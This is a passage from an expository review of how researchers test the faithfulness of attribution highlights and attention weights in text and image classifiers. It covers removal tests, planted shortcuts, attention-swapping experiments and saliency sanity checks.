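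They make every method keep the same expected share of the words, π, by raising each attribution score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals π. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the first method keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 2. If we set π to 0.5, α is 1/2 for the first method, and its scores become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods ranked the words identically before the correction, and after it they get the same result.

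Huang and Chan repeat the test for all values of π and plot the results. A method that does well on sufficiency when π is small has found a few words that are nearly enough by themselves. Huang and Chan first let the model recalculate its attention weights for the altered text, so it can shift weight to other words when some are missing. They also run the test with the weights fixed at their values for the original text, which shows more directly what each word contributed there.

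On Llama and Mistral models, the paper's own highlighting method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness after the correction. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because a word whose numbers are all zero is as unlike the text these models were trained on as a missing word is.

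### Comparing highlights before and after an adversarial change

Manna and Sett test highlights without leaving gaps in the text. They make small changes to a text until the model changes its decision, which produces an adversarial example, and then compare the highlights for the two versions. They reason that if the model gives a different answer, it must have different grounds, so a faithful highlight should change too. They call the size of the change in the highlights the explanation's adversarial sensitivity.

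They produced the altered texts in three ways: by swapping words for similar ones, by changing individual characters, and by changing details such as names and numbers. They kept an altered text only if the model was at least 70 percent confident in its new answer. They then compared the order in which each method ranked the words before and after:

distance = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

Here τ is a rank correlation between −1 and 1. The distance is 0 if the order stays the same, 0.5 if the two orders are unrelated and 1 if the order is reversed.

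Manna and Sett tested six methods on three datasets with two models. These are four of the results for BERT on short film reviews, where the altered texts contain swapped words:

| Method | Adversarial sensitivity | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.36 |

LIME does well on both comprehensiveness and adversarial sensitivity. Plain gradients beat gradient times input on comprehensiveness but are far behind it on adversarial sensitivity. Manna and Sett conclude that removal tests are inconsistent with their own test for most methods. They recommend theirs as a basic requirement for a faithful method, without claiming that meeting it is enough.

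Meeting the requirement isn't enough, because random highlights would score about 0.5, roughly the same as integrated gradients and much more than plain gradients. It is also doubtful that a faithful method must meet it. For example, a linear model might add up fixed points for each word and reject a comment above a certain total. Replacing one word with a milder synonym can bring the total below the limit, while every other word keeps its points. Highlights that show each word's points toward "toxic" will hardly change and will fail the test, while highlights that show points toward whichever label the model chose will reverse their order and pass, even though both describe the model perfectly. The high distances for methods that keep signs may partly reflect this switch of labels.

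## Testing against a reason planted in advance

Researchers can plant a reason in a classifier and check whether an explanation finds it, whereas removal tests have no known correct answer to compare against. If researchers insert a made-up word into some of the training comments and label all of those comments toxic, the classifier learns to rely on that word, and a faithful explanation should highlight it. As with the toy classifier that rejects every comment about the mayor, the reason is known in advance, but this classifier is a real neural network and still has to judge ordinary comments.

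### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single word that decides the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert artificial words at random positions, and give each copy the label that the shortcut prescribes. Add these copies to the original data, which makes it 20 percent larger. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
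3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first classifier relies on the shortcut.
5. Compute attribution scores for the planted test texts with each explanation method.
6. Count how often the planted words get the highest scores.

The fourth step justifies calling the planted words the true reason. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7 percent of the planted test texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50 percent, the same as guessing. The labels of the planted texts have nothing to do with their other words, so the classifiers trained on the mixed data could only have succeeded by using the planted ones. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points at most. The results were very similar when the planted words contradicted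 each text's original label.

There were three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one artificial token decided the label, with "#0" meaning non-toxic and "#1" meaning toxic. In the second, these tokens counted only if another artificial token was also in the text. In the third, the text contained both "#0" and "#1", and whichever came first decided the label. The two-token versions imitate shortcuts like "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone doesn't reveal the rating. Classifiers trained on reviews with such ratings learn to largely ignore everything else.

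Bastings and colleagues score each method by its precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens that it should find:

precision at k = (planted tokens in the top k, summed over all texts) / (k × number of texts)

Suppose each of four texts contains a planted pair of tokens, so k is 2. If a method's top two tokens include both planted tokens in the first text, one each in the second and third, and none in the fourth, its precision is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/(2 × 4), or 50 percent.

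A second measure, the mean rank, shows how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. If they are in positions 1 and 7, the rank is 7. A method can do better on one measure and worse on the other. In one toxicity test of two ways of condensing gradients, the method with the higher precision (60 percent rather than 56) had the worse mean rank (21 rather than 13). It found one token of the pair slightly more often but ranked the other much lower.

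### Early results on BERT and LSTM models

These 2021 experiments compare BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The table gives precision on short film reviews. The gradient scores ignore the signs of the slopes, and LIME uses 3,000 copies of each text.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
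|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

Plain gradients were almost perfect on BERT but found only about half of the planted tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A developer who tested the methods on only one network would therefore choose the wrong method for the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry each word's numbers past the layers unchanged.

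A method that found a simple shortcut could also fail on a harder one. For the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient times input always found a single planted token, but its precision fell to 35 percent for a token in context. The mean rank was 212, so a reader would have had to go through most of the review to find both tokens.

A method's settings could matter as much as the choice of method. In long reviews with one planted token, gradients on BERT gave that token a mean rank of 1 when the signs of the slopes were ignored, but 132 when the slopes were averaged. With integrated gradients, the mean rank varied between 1 and 120 depending on the baseline. LIME's results depended on what replaced the removed words. For a token in context in short reviews, its precision on BERT was 88 percent with the placeholder for unknown words and 62 percent with the one for hidden words, possibly because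 only the placeholder for unknown words appeared when BERT was trained for this task.

Bastings and colleagues recommend using the size of gradients, ignoring their signs, to find simple word combinations in BERT. Their experiments covered only English texts with two possible labels, and each reported number comes from a single training run.

### Planting the reason in a document

People now often give a language model a document and ask it a question. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this use by planting the reason in the document instead of the training data.

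In one test, researchers first asked the model a question without a document to find out what it had learned, for example that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport. They then added a passage that put the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, since it would have answered "Newport" from memory. This method requires no retraining, so it tests the finished model.

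There were four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the model reads | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage that puts the club in Ankara | Newport, Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A passage that puts a wrestling company in Santiago | Newport, Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | One passage that puts the club in Ankara and another that puts it in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | The wrestling passage and the Ankara passage | Santiago, Ankara |

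The five models were GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters. The questions came from four existing datasets. The explanation methods included leaving one token out, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer. A head is one of the sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel.

The fourth method, MechLight, is Sun and colleagues' own. It searches all layers for the head that most raises the logit of the model's answer relative to that of the competing answer, then highlights the tokens that head weighted most. It therefore requires the competing answer, which a person using a chatbot usually doesn't know.

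Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest attribution scores in the passage reduced the uncertainty about which source the model had used. The scale runs from 0 percent, when the scores give no information about the source, to 100 percent, when they always identify it. In the conflicting scenario, where the answer came from either the passage or the model's memory, leaving one token out reduced the uncertainty by 19.8 percent and MechLight by 16.5 percent, but integrated gradients and attention reduced it by only about 9 percent. When the model had used one of two passages, MechLight reduced the uncertainty by 24.9 percent, the best result in either scenario, and leaving one token out reduced it by 17.9 percent.

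Integrated gradients were much better at finding the answer within the passage. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the answer's position in the ranking. If the answer comes first in one case, second in another and tenth in a third, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. With a single conflicting passage, the medians were 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for leaving one token out, while attention averaged 0.147. So integrated gradients often put "Ankara" near the top when the model had copied it, but their scores were little help in telling whether the model had used the passage or answered from memory.

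The settings may be partly responsible for the poor result of integrated gradients. Sun and colleagues used only 10 steps, fewer than the method usually needs. They also used padding as the baseline, which did badly on BERT with long reviews. The result counts against integrated gradients with these settings, and a fairer test would try more steps and other baselines.

All four methods did worse with longer passages. The passages are short sentences in two of the datasets and about 15 times as long, roughly a paragraph, in the other two. In one of the datasets with longer passages, all the methods did poorly at ranking the answer among the top ten tokens. Sun and colleagues examined 200 cases in which the model had copied the answer but the top five tokens didn't include it. The highlights often fell on punctuation or words like "the" in short passages, and on names and descriptions next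 to the answer in longer ones. In other cases they fell on words in the question, such as "who".

The order of two long passages also affected the highlights. Two methods, leaving one token out and integrated gradients, tended to favor the second passage even when the answer came from the first, while attention and MechLight tended to favor the first. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern, so their content wasn't the cause. Sun and colleagues can't tell whether the bias comes from the models, the explanation methods or both. Either way, someone using the highlights to check an answer against two reports could end up reading the wrong one.

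These results may not hold for much larger models or for models trained to follow instructions. The test also requires a short answer that appears word for word in the passage, so it doesn't apply directly to summaries or to answers that combine several documents.

### Making the planted reason the only one

A planted shortcut is a reliable test of an explanation only if the model has to use the shortcut. Early tests on images didn't always ensure this. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared models for which certain features were known to matter more or less, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) found that attribution methods could reveal a model's reliance on the background of a picture, but couldn't conclusively identify mislabeled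 training examples.

In the background test, all the dogs had one kind of background and all the birds another. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on these pictures and found that it could classify them accurately from either the animal alone or the background alone. A highlight on the dog might therefore have been faithful, even though the answer key counted it as wrong.

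Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original labels unreliable. In a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability r and switch it otherwise, then add a mark that matches the new label. Without the mark, a model's expected accuracy is at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, the original picture is useless for predicting the label, so a model with 95 percent accuracy must be using the mark.

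They trained 100 models to tell similar bird species apart, using random labels and one of five marks: a watermark, a blurred edge, a darker center, a stripe of shifted color or a stripe of random pixels. About 70 of the models exceeded 95 percent accuracy. A faithful method should have given nearly all of its attribution to the area where the mark could appear. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent, but a random highlight would have scored 40 percent because the area covered that much of the picture.

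The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing. Suppose a model labels a picture "tern" if the picture has a watermark and "not a tern" otherwise. The true reason for the second label is that the watermark is missing, so there is nothing in the picture to highlight. Methods that remove parts of the picture can hide an existing watermark, but they can't easily create a missing one. The same problem arises with text when a classifier accepts a comment because it contains no insults.

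An explanation method should find a less visible mark as easily as an obvious one if the model relies on both equally. SHAP found larger watermarks more reliably, and no other combination of method and mark showed a consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need help with the less visible marks, because they can often see the obvious ones for themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones, and trained an LSTM that classified over 97 percent correctly. The articles got 8.6 percent of the attention, little more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. In a second version, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles got about 12 percent of the attention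 on average, while the useless ones in the first half got about 13 percent.

The numbers representing the other words may already have contained information from the articles, so the attention on those words wasn't necessarily misplaced. But someone who treated the attention weights as highlighted evidence would miss the true reason.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train a similar one that has to use a known feature and check whether their explanation method finds it. A moderation site could plant a token in its comments and use the results to choose between explanation methods and settings.

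### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all the tests described so far, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

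The researchers trained models on X-rays and dog photographs with one of three planted shortcuts: a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. To check whether a model used the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other classes. They called a model faulty if this changed its answer to the class paired with the shortcut more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if the rate was below 10 percent for every shortcut.

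They then compared the highlights on tagged pictures with an ideal highlight that marks only the tag. On their measure of visual similarity, identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. These are the results for X-rays of hands. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
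| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Doesn't rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods could find a tag when the researchers knew where to look. The second row shows that the highlights often marked the tag even when the model didn't use it. So an engineer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that her model is faulty until she adds the tag to other X-rays and checks whether the answers change. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

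If the engineer sees only X-rays without the tag, the highlight can't mark it, so she would have to notice something odd in what it does mark. Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty and normal models on such X-rays and concluded that the highlights didn't reveal the problem. Their figures alone don't establish this, because the highlights did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But a difference doesn't tell the engineer what is wrong, and she has no normal model to compare with hers.

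They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some were told beforehand about possible shortcuts. For faulty models, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad highlights, whether or not people knew about the shortcuts. The highlights made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Only the group that knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user has chosen to test.

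The students in the earlier wolf and husky experiment did much better with LIME, but many had already suspected that the model was relying on snow. The experiment shows that highlights can help people confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that highlights can lead people to form one. Adebayo's 2020 study also found that people failed to identify faulty models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

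Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that highlights may contain more information than people can see. They also object that the 2022 measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, completely random highlights scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, compared with 1 for ideal highlights.

Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier, which predicts from a highlight whether the model being explained is faulty. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes, and used 70 of each to train the second classifier. On highlights from the remaining models, it was right 80 percent of the time for a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for random noise, where chance would give 50 percent. For pictures from the planted class that didn't contain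 the shortcut, it was right 84 to 90 percent of the time.

So the highlights contained traces of the fault, even when the shortcut was missing from the picture. But the second classifier had learned from many models with the same shortcut, and anyone who can build such a collection already knows the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't see these traces, and call for new techniques that use them.

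### Whether planted reasons are too simple

A planted token is much simpler than most real reasons. It is new to the model and settles the label by itself or with one other token, whereas a real classifier may combine weak evidence from a dozen familiar words. A method that finds the token may still miss the real reasons for an ordinary decision. A method's failure to find the token could also be partly due to the artificial setup. Gradient times input, for example, depends on the numbers that represent the token, and these may be unusual for a token the model has only recently learned.

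*AttributionLab* (2023) proposes fully synthetic tests. It concedes that they may look primitive compared with real data, but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before people use them. If a method fails such a test by missing a word that decides the label on its own, developers have little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. Success is less informative. Bastings and colleagues found that methods that always found one planted token missed many of the planted pairs. They also argue that highlights are best suited to revealing shortcuts that are single words or short phrases. A dozen highlighted words would hardly help anyone discover a rule about grammar, even if every highlight were faithful.

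*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) makes the test more natural by joining real sentences from different classes, such as two positive and two negative excerpts from film reviews. If a method explains the label "positive", its positive scores should fall on the positive excerpts and its negative scores on the negative ones. The result is the share of the total attribution that falls where it should, after a correction for the length of each excerpt. Suppose the positive excerpts get scores of 0.6 and −0.1, and the negative ones get 0.1 and −0.2. Ignoring the signs, the scores add up to 1.0. The 0.6 and 0.2 are in the right place, so the result is 80 percent.

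On short film reviews, integrated gradients scored 92 percent and LIME 90 percent, while averaged gradients and gradient times input scored about 50 percent, no better than chance. The poor result for averaged gradients agrees with the planted-token test. The gradients that did well on BERT ignore signs, so they can't distinguish evidence for "positive" from evidence against it. They would probably score about 50 percent on this test too.

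In the more natural test, the correct answer is less certain, because a positive review can contain criticism. A method that correctly marks the criticism as evidence against "positive" would lose points for it. Mariotti and colleagues reduce this problem by using only excerpts that the model classifies correctly in isolation, but can't eliminate it.

Like retraining after removal, planting a token in the training data produces a different model from the one people want explained. The moderation site's dry run would show which explanation method works on a classifier of the same type with a known shortcut, but the classifier the site uses may have learned something else.

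## Testing by altering the model

Removal tests change the text, but we can also keep the text the same and change the model. If a highlight describes the model, it should then change too. Suppose we change the toy classifier to reject comments containing "idiot" instead of "mayor". A method that still highlights "mayor" in "The mayor is an idiot" can't be describing the new classifier, and may never have described the old one.

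Some researchers change a model's attention weights, which people often read as an explanation, and check whether the decision changes. If very different attention weights lead to the same decision, a highlight based on them explains little. Others replace the numbers the model learned in training with random ones and check whether the highlights change.

### Swapping attention weights

Attention weights, which set each word's share in an average, are part of the model, so some researchers considered them a built-in explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as a cautionary example and argue that models that supposedly explain themselves should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

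Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran such tests on networks with three parts. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word, an attention layer takes a weighted average of these lists, and a last step turns the average into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention is faithful, it should roughly agree with other attribution scores, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

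They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradients and by leaving one word out. They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging. The table gives the rank correlations, with a range where the two predicted classes had different averages:

| Task | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leaving one word out | Simpler network: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
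| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A low correlation between two rankings doesn't show which one is wrong, and Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the correct answer. They also concede that ranking many unimportant words in arbitrary order could lower the correlation. But this should also lower the correlation between the rankings from gradients and from leaving out one word at a time, and those two generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

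In their second experiment, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the network's score. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the score by no more than 0.01. One film review called the movie "a waste of time". The network's attention was mainly on "waste", and it gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. Shuffling typically changed this score by only 0.006, and the search found weights that favored "was" and still gave 0.01.

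Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" would be misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. For many other texts, they also found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was recognizing diabetes in hospital notes. When the network detected diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the prediction, probably because only a few words in the note indicated the disease.

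A small example shows why the weights often matter so little. Suppose the attention layer takes a weighted average of one number per word in "what a waste", with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If each number depends only on its own word, the numbers might be 0, 0 and −5, which gives an average of −4. Swapping the weights of "what" and "waste" changes the average to −0.5. But an LSTM passes information along the sentence before the attention layer, so all three numbers may be −4, in which case the average is −4 whatever the weights are.

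In the second case "waste" may still be the reason for the prediction, because it made all three numbers negative. So a successful swap shows that the attention weights weren't evidence for highlighting "waste", not that it was the wrong word to highlight. Jain and Wallace also suspect that the LSTM's mixing of words plays a role, and the simpler network, which doesn't mix them, had much higher correlations.

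### Setting attention weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether attention identifies the most important of the items it averages, even if those items no longer correspond neatly to single words. Their models predicted the topic of a question or the rating in a review. Some averaged over words, and others combined the words into sentences and then averaged over sentences.

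Serrano and Smith set an attention weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they still added up to 1, and ran the last step of the model. Without the scaling, the weighted average would have shrunk toward zero in a way that never occurred in training.

Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. When the random item had more effect, its weight was usually close to the largest. This is evidence in favor of attention, but the effects were often tiny. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had about the same effect. In the models that averaged over sentences and used a recurrent network related to the LSTM, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset.

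They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks the items well, removing a few from the top should be enough. They compared the attention order with a random order and with one based on the gradient for each attention weight. Attention often did better than the random order. But in all 16 models that mixed information between words before applying attention, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

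The results depended heavily on the amount of mixing. Models that combined each word only with its close neighbors changed their decisions after fewer removals than models that read the whole text in sequence. In models without any mixing, attention was about as good as gradients or better. This fits the explanation that attention is a reasonably good guide to the mixed items but not to the original words. In some models that averaged over hundreds of words, the decision changed only after most of the words were removed, and a highlight that long would be of little use.

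### Whether the weights can be swapped freely

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but reject their test of swapping attention weights. The network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. The swapped weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a trained network. For a typical long film review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output number steady, so its success isn't surprising.

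They also object that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. This is right if a highlight only has to show words that are enough for the decision. In a comment with two insults, for example, either may be enough. The objection is weaker if the highlight is supposed to show what the decision depended on. In that case, Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all the valid reasons.

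Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests for deciding whether attention is informative in a given case:

- **Equal weights.** Train the network with the same attention weight for every word. If it does just as well, it didn't need attention, and its attention weights can't explain much.
- **Repeated training.** Train the network several times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary anyway.
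- **Guiding a simpler network.** Give the LSTM's attention weights to a network that sees each word in isolation, and check whether they help it.
- **A trained adversary.** Train a second network to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights that are as different as possible.

The table shows the results of all but the repeated training. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a network finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The best possible score is 1.

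| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler network, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler network, its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler network, from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler network, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

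On two further tasks, with news articles and discussion posts, equal weights lowered the LSTM's score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks from the dispute. One of them was the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. When Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated the training, the attention weights stayed much the same for short film reviews but varied a lot for hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those notes is less impressive than it looked.

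The adversary's training minimizes this quantity:

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention differ from the original's. On long film reviews, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, where the maximum is about 0.69. A larger λ raised the attention difference to 0.615, with an F1 score of 0.905. So a single network can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention across a whole dataset, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found this harder than adjusting the attention for each text separately.

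"Attention is not not Explanation" treats the results of a simpler network, which was given the LSTM's attention weights, as evidence that ordinary attention is meaningful. Those weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights were worse than equal ones on both film-review datasets. But this shows only that the LSTM's attention picks out words that are useful for the task. The simpler network is a different model that learns from the correct labels, so its success can't show that the LSTM relied on those words. Tests that retrain a model after removing the highlighted evidence have the same limitation.

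The adversary is also a different model, and it may reach its predictions in another way. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using such a network as a counterexample depends on the model assumption, which is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Without that assumption, each network's attention could be faithful to that network.

In these LSTM networks, attention agreed only weakly with other attribution scores, and the prediction often didn't depend on the particular weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed the second finding with a better method. But Jain and Wallace's conclusion that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations is too broad. Their own results were much more favorable to attention for networks that don't mix words and for detecting diabetes, and attention learns something real about which words matter for a task. Still, none of the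 three papers shows that a word with a large attention weight caused the decision. The tests with planted articles are clearer evidence against assuming that it did, because the LSTM had to use the articles but gave them hardly more attention than other words.

### Attention in current language models

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction. They find that people usually want to know which input words were most relevant to the prediction, and that the person asking is usually a developer. Gradients, removal and similar methods address that question directly. They see no compelling reason to use attention instead, although it conveniently provides one number per word. A developer who follows their advice must still choose among the other methods, which also disagree with one another.

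Other researchers tried instead to make attention a better explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, including training that concentrates the weights on fewer words and scores that account for the size of the numbers being averaged. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a later overview of the dispute, which concluded that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

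The 2019 experiments mostly used networks with one or two attention layers, far fewer than current language models have, and Serrano and Smith warned that larger models might behave differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides some evidence about larger models. The researchers told a language model not to use a particular word and compared the cases in which it avoided the word with those in which it used it. They measured attention at the point where the model would produce either that word or a different one.

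The analysis concentrated on cases with strong pressure to use the forbidden word, where most of the failures occurred. That word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 percent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both. Someone looking at these weights couldn't have told whether the model would obey. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which shows where the model can draw information from but not how it uses it.

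These figures are averages over sets of weights and layers, so a few influential sets, like those MechLight searches for, could still have differed. Attention is still used: Sun includes it among the methods for scoring words, while citing all three 2019 papers. In Basu and Chakraborty's removal tests, attention did worse than random less often than gradients did. It can be a useful starting point, but its scores need the same checks as any others.

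### Replacing trained weights with random numbers

Attention weights are part of the model, so researchers can replace them and see whether the decision changes. They can't do this with gradients or integrated gradients, which a separate procedure computes afterward. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test these methods by changing the model and checking whether the highlights change.

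They were concerned that people judge highlights on pictures by eye. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. If it outlines a bird, the result looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", but the program has no access to the model. To find out whether explanation methods behave in the same way, they proposed this procedure:

1. Compute the highlight for a picture with the trained network.
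2. Replace the trained weights in the last layer with random numbers and compute the highlight again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new highlight is to the original.

They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others intact. In a separate test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It memorized more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a highlight on a medical scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, the highlight can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

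Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of a picture. Guided backpropagation failed because its highlights hardly changed even when the network was completely random. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. A combination of GradCAM and guided backpropagation also failed.

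The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. After several rounds of randomization, people could still recognize the bird in the highlights, and the pixel rankings remained similar if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the last layers.

Multiplication by the input explains much of this. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0. Multiplying a gradient by 0 gives 0, whatever the network has learned, so the highlight has the shape of the digit even for an untrained network.

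Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that text behaves differently from pictures in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. After they randomized the last layer of a BERT classifier for film reviews, the integrated gradients typically had almost no similarity to the originals. The method adds up the scores for the hundreds of numbers behind each word, and positive and negative scores partly cancel out, so the input's own pattern isn't visible in the result. Kokhlikyan and colleagues checked only about ten texts, but this is a good reason not to reject a method for text because it failed on pictures.

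### How the task and the similarity measure affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can make a method fail the test. In a picture that contains only a digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight for a trained network. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The two highlights will then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly.

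They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, they placed together photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso from the first and a baboon from the second, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test that used pictures of digits with added shapes, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

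So guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld compared the highlights by eye, and their results don't solve the problem with ordinary pictures. If a trained and an untrained network produce the same highlight, a developer can't use it to see what training changed, whichever of the two explanations is correct.

The similarity measure causes a separate problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine a common measure called structural similarity. One of the factors in its formula is:

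(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two highlights, σ_AB is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is about 0.60 when the covariance is 0.6 and about 0.005 when it is 0. A method that marks random pixels has a covariance of about 0 with any other highlight, so it scores almost perfectly on a test where lower similarity is better.

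Gradients in deep networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they do so well in these tests. The choice of similarity measure also matters. In the original experiments, GradCAM's structural similarity after randomization was about as high as that of the two methods that failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the same procedure to a newer image model, finds more similarity with an ordinary correlation of the scores than with a correlation of their ranks.

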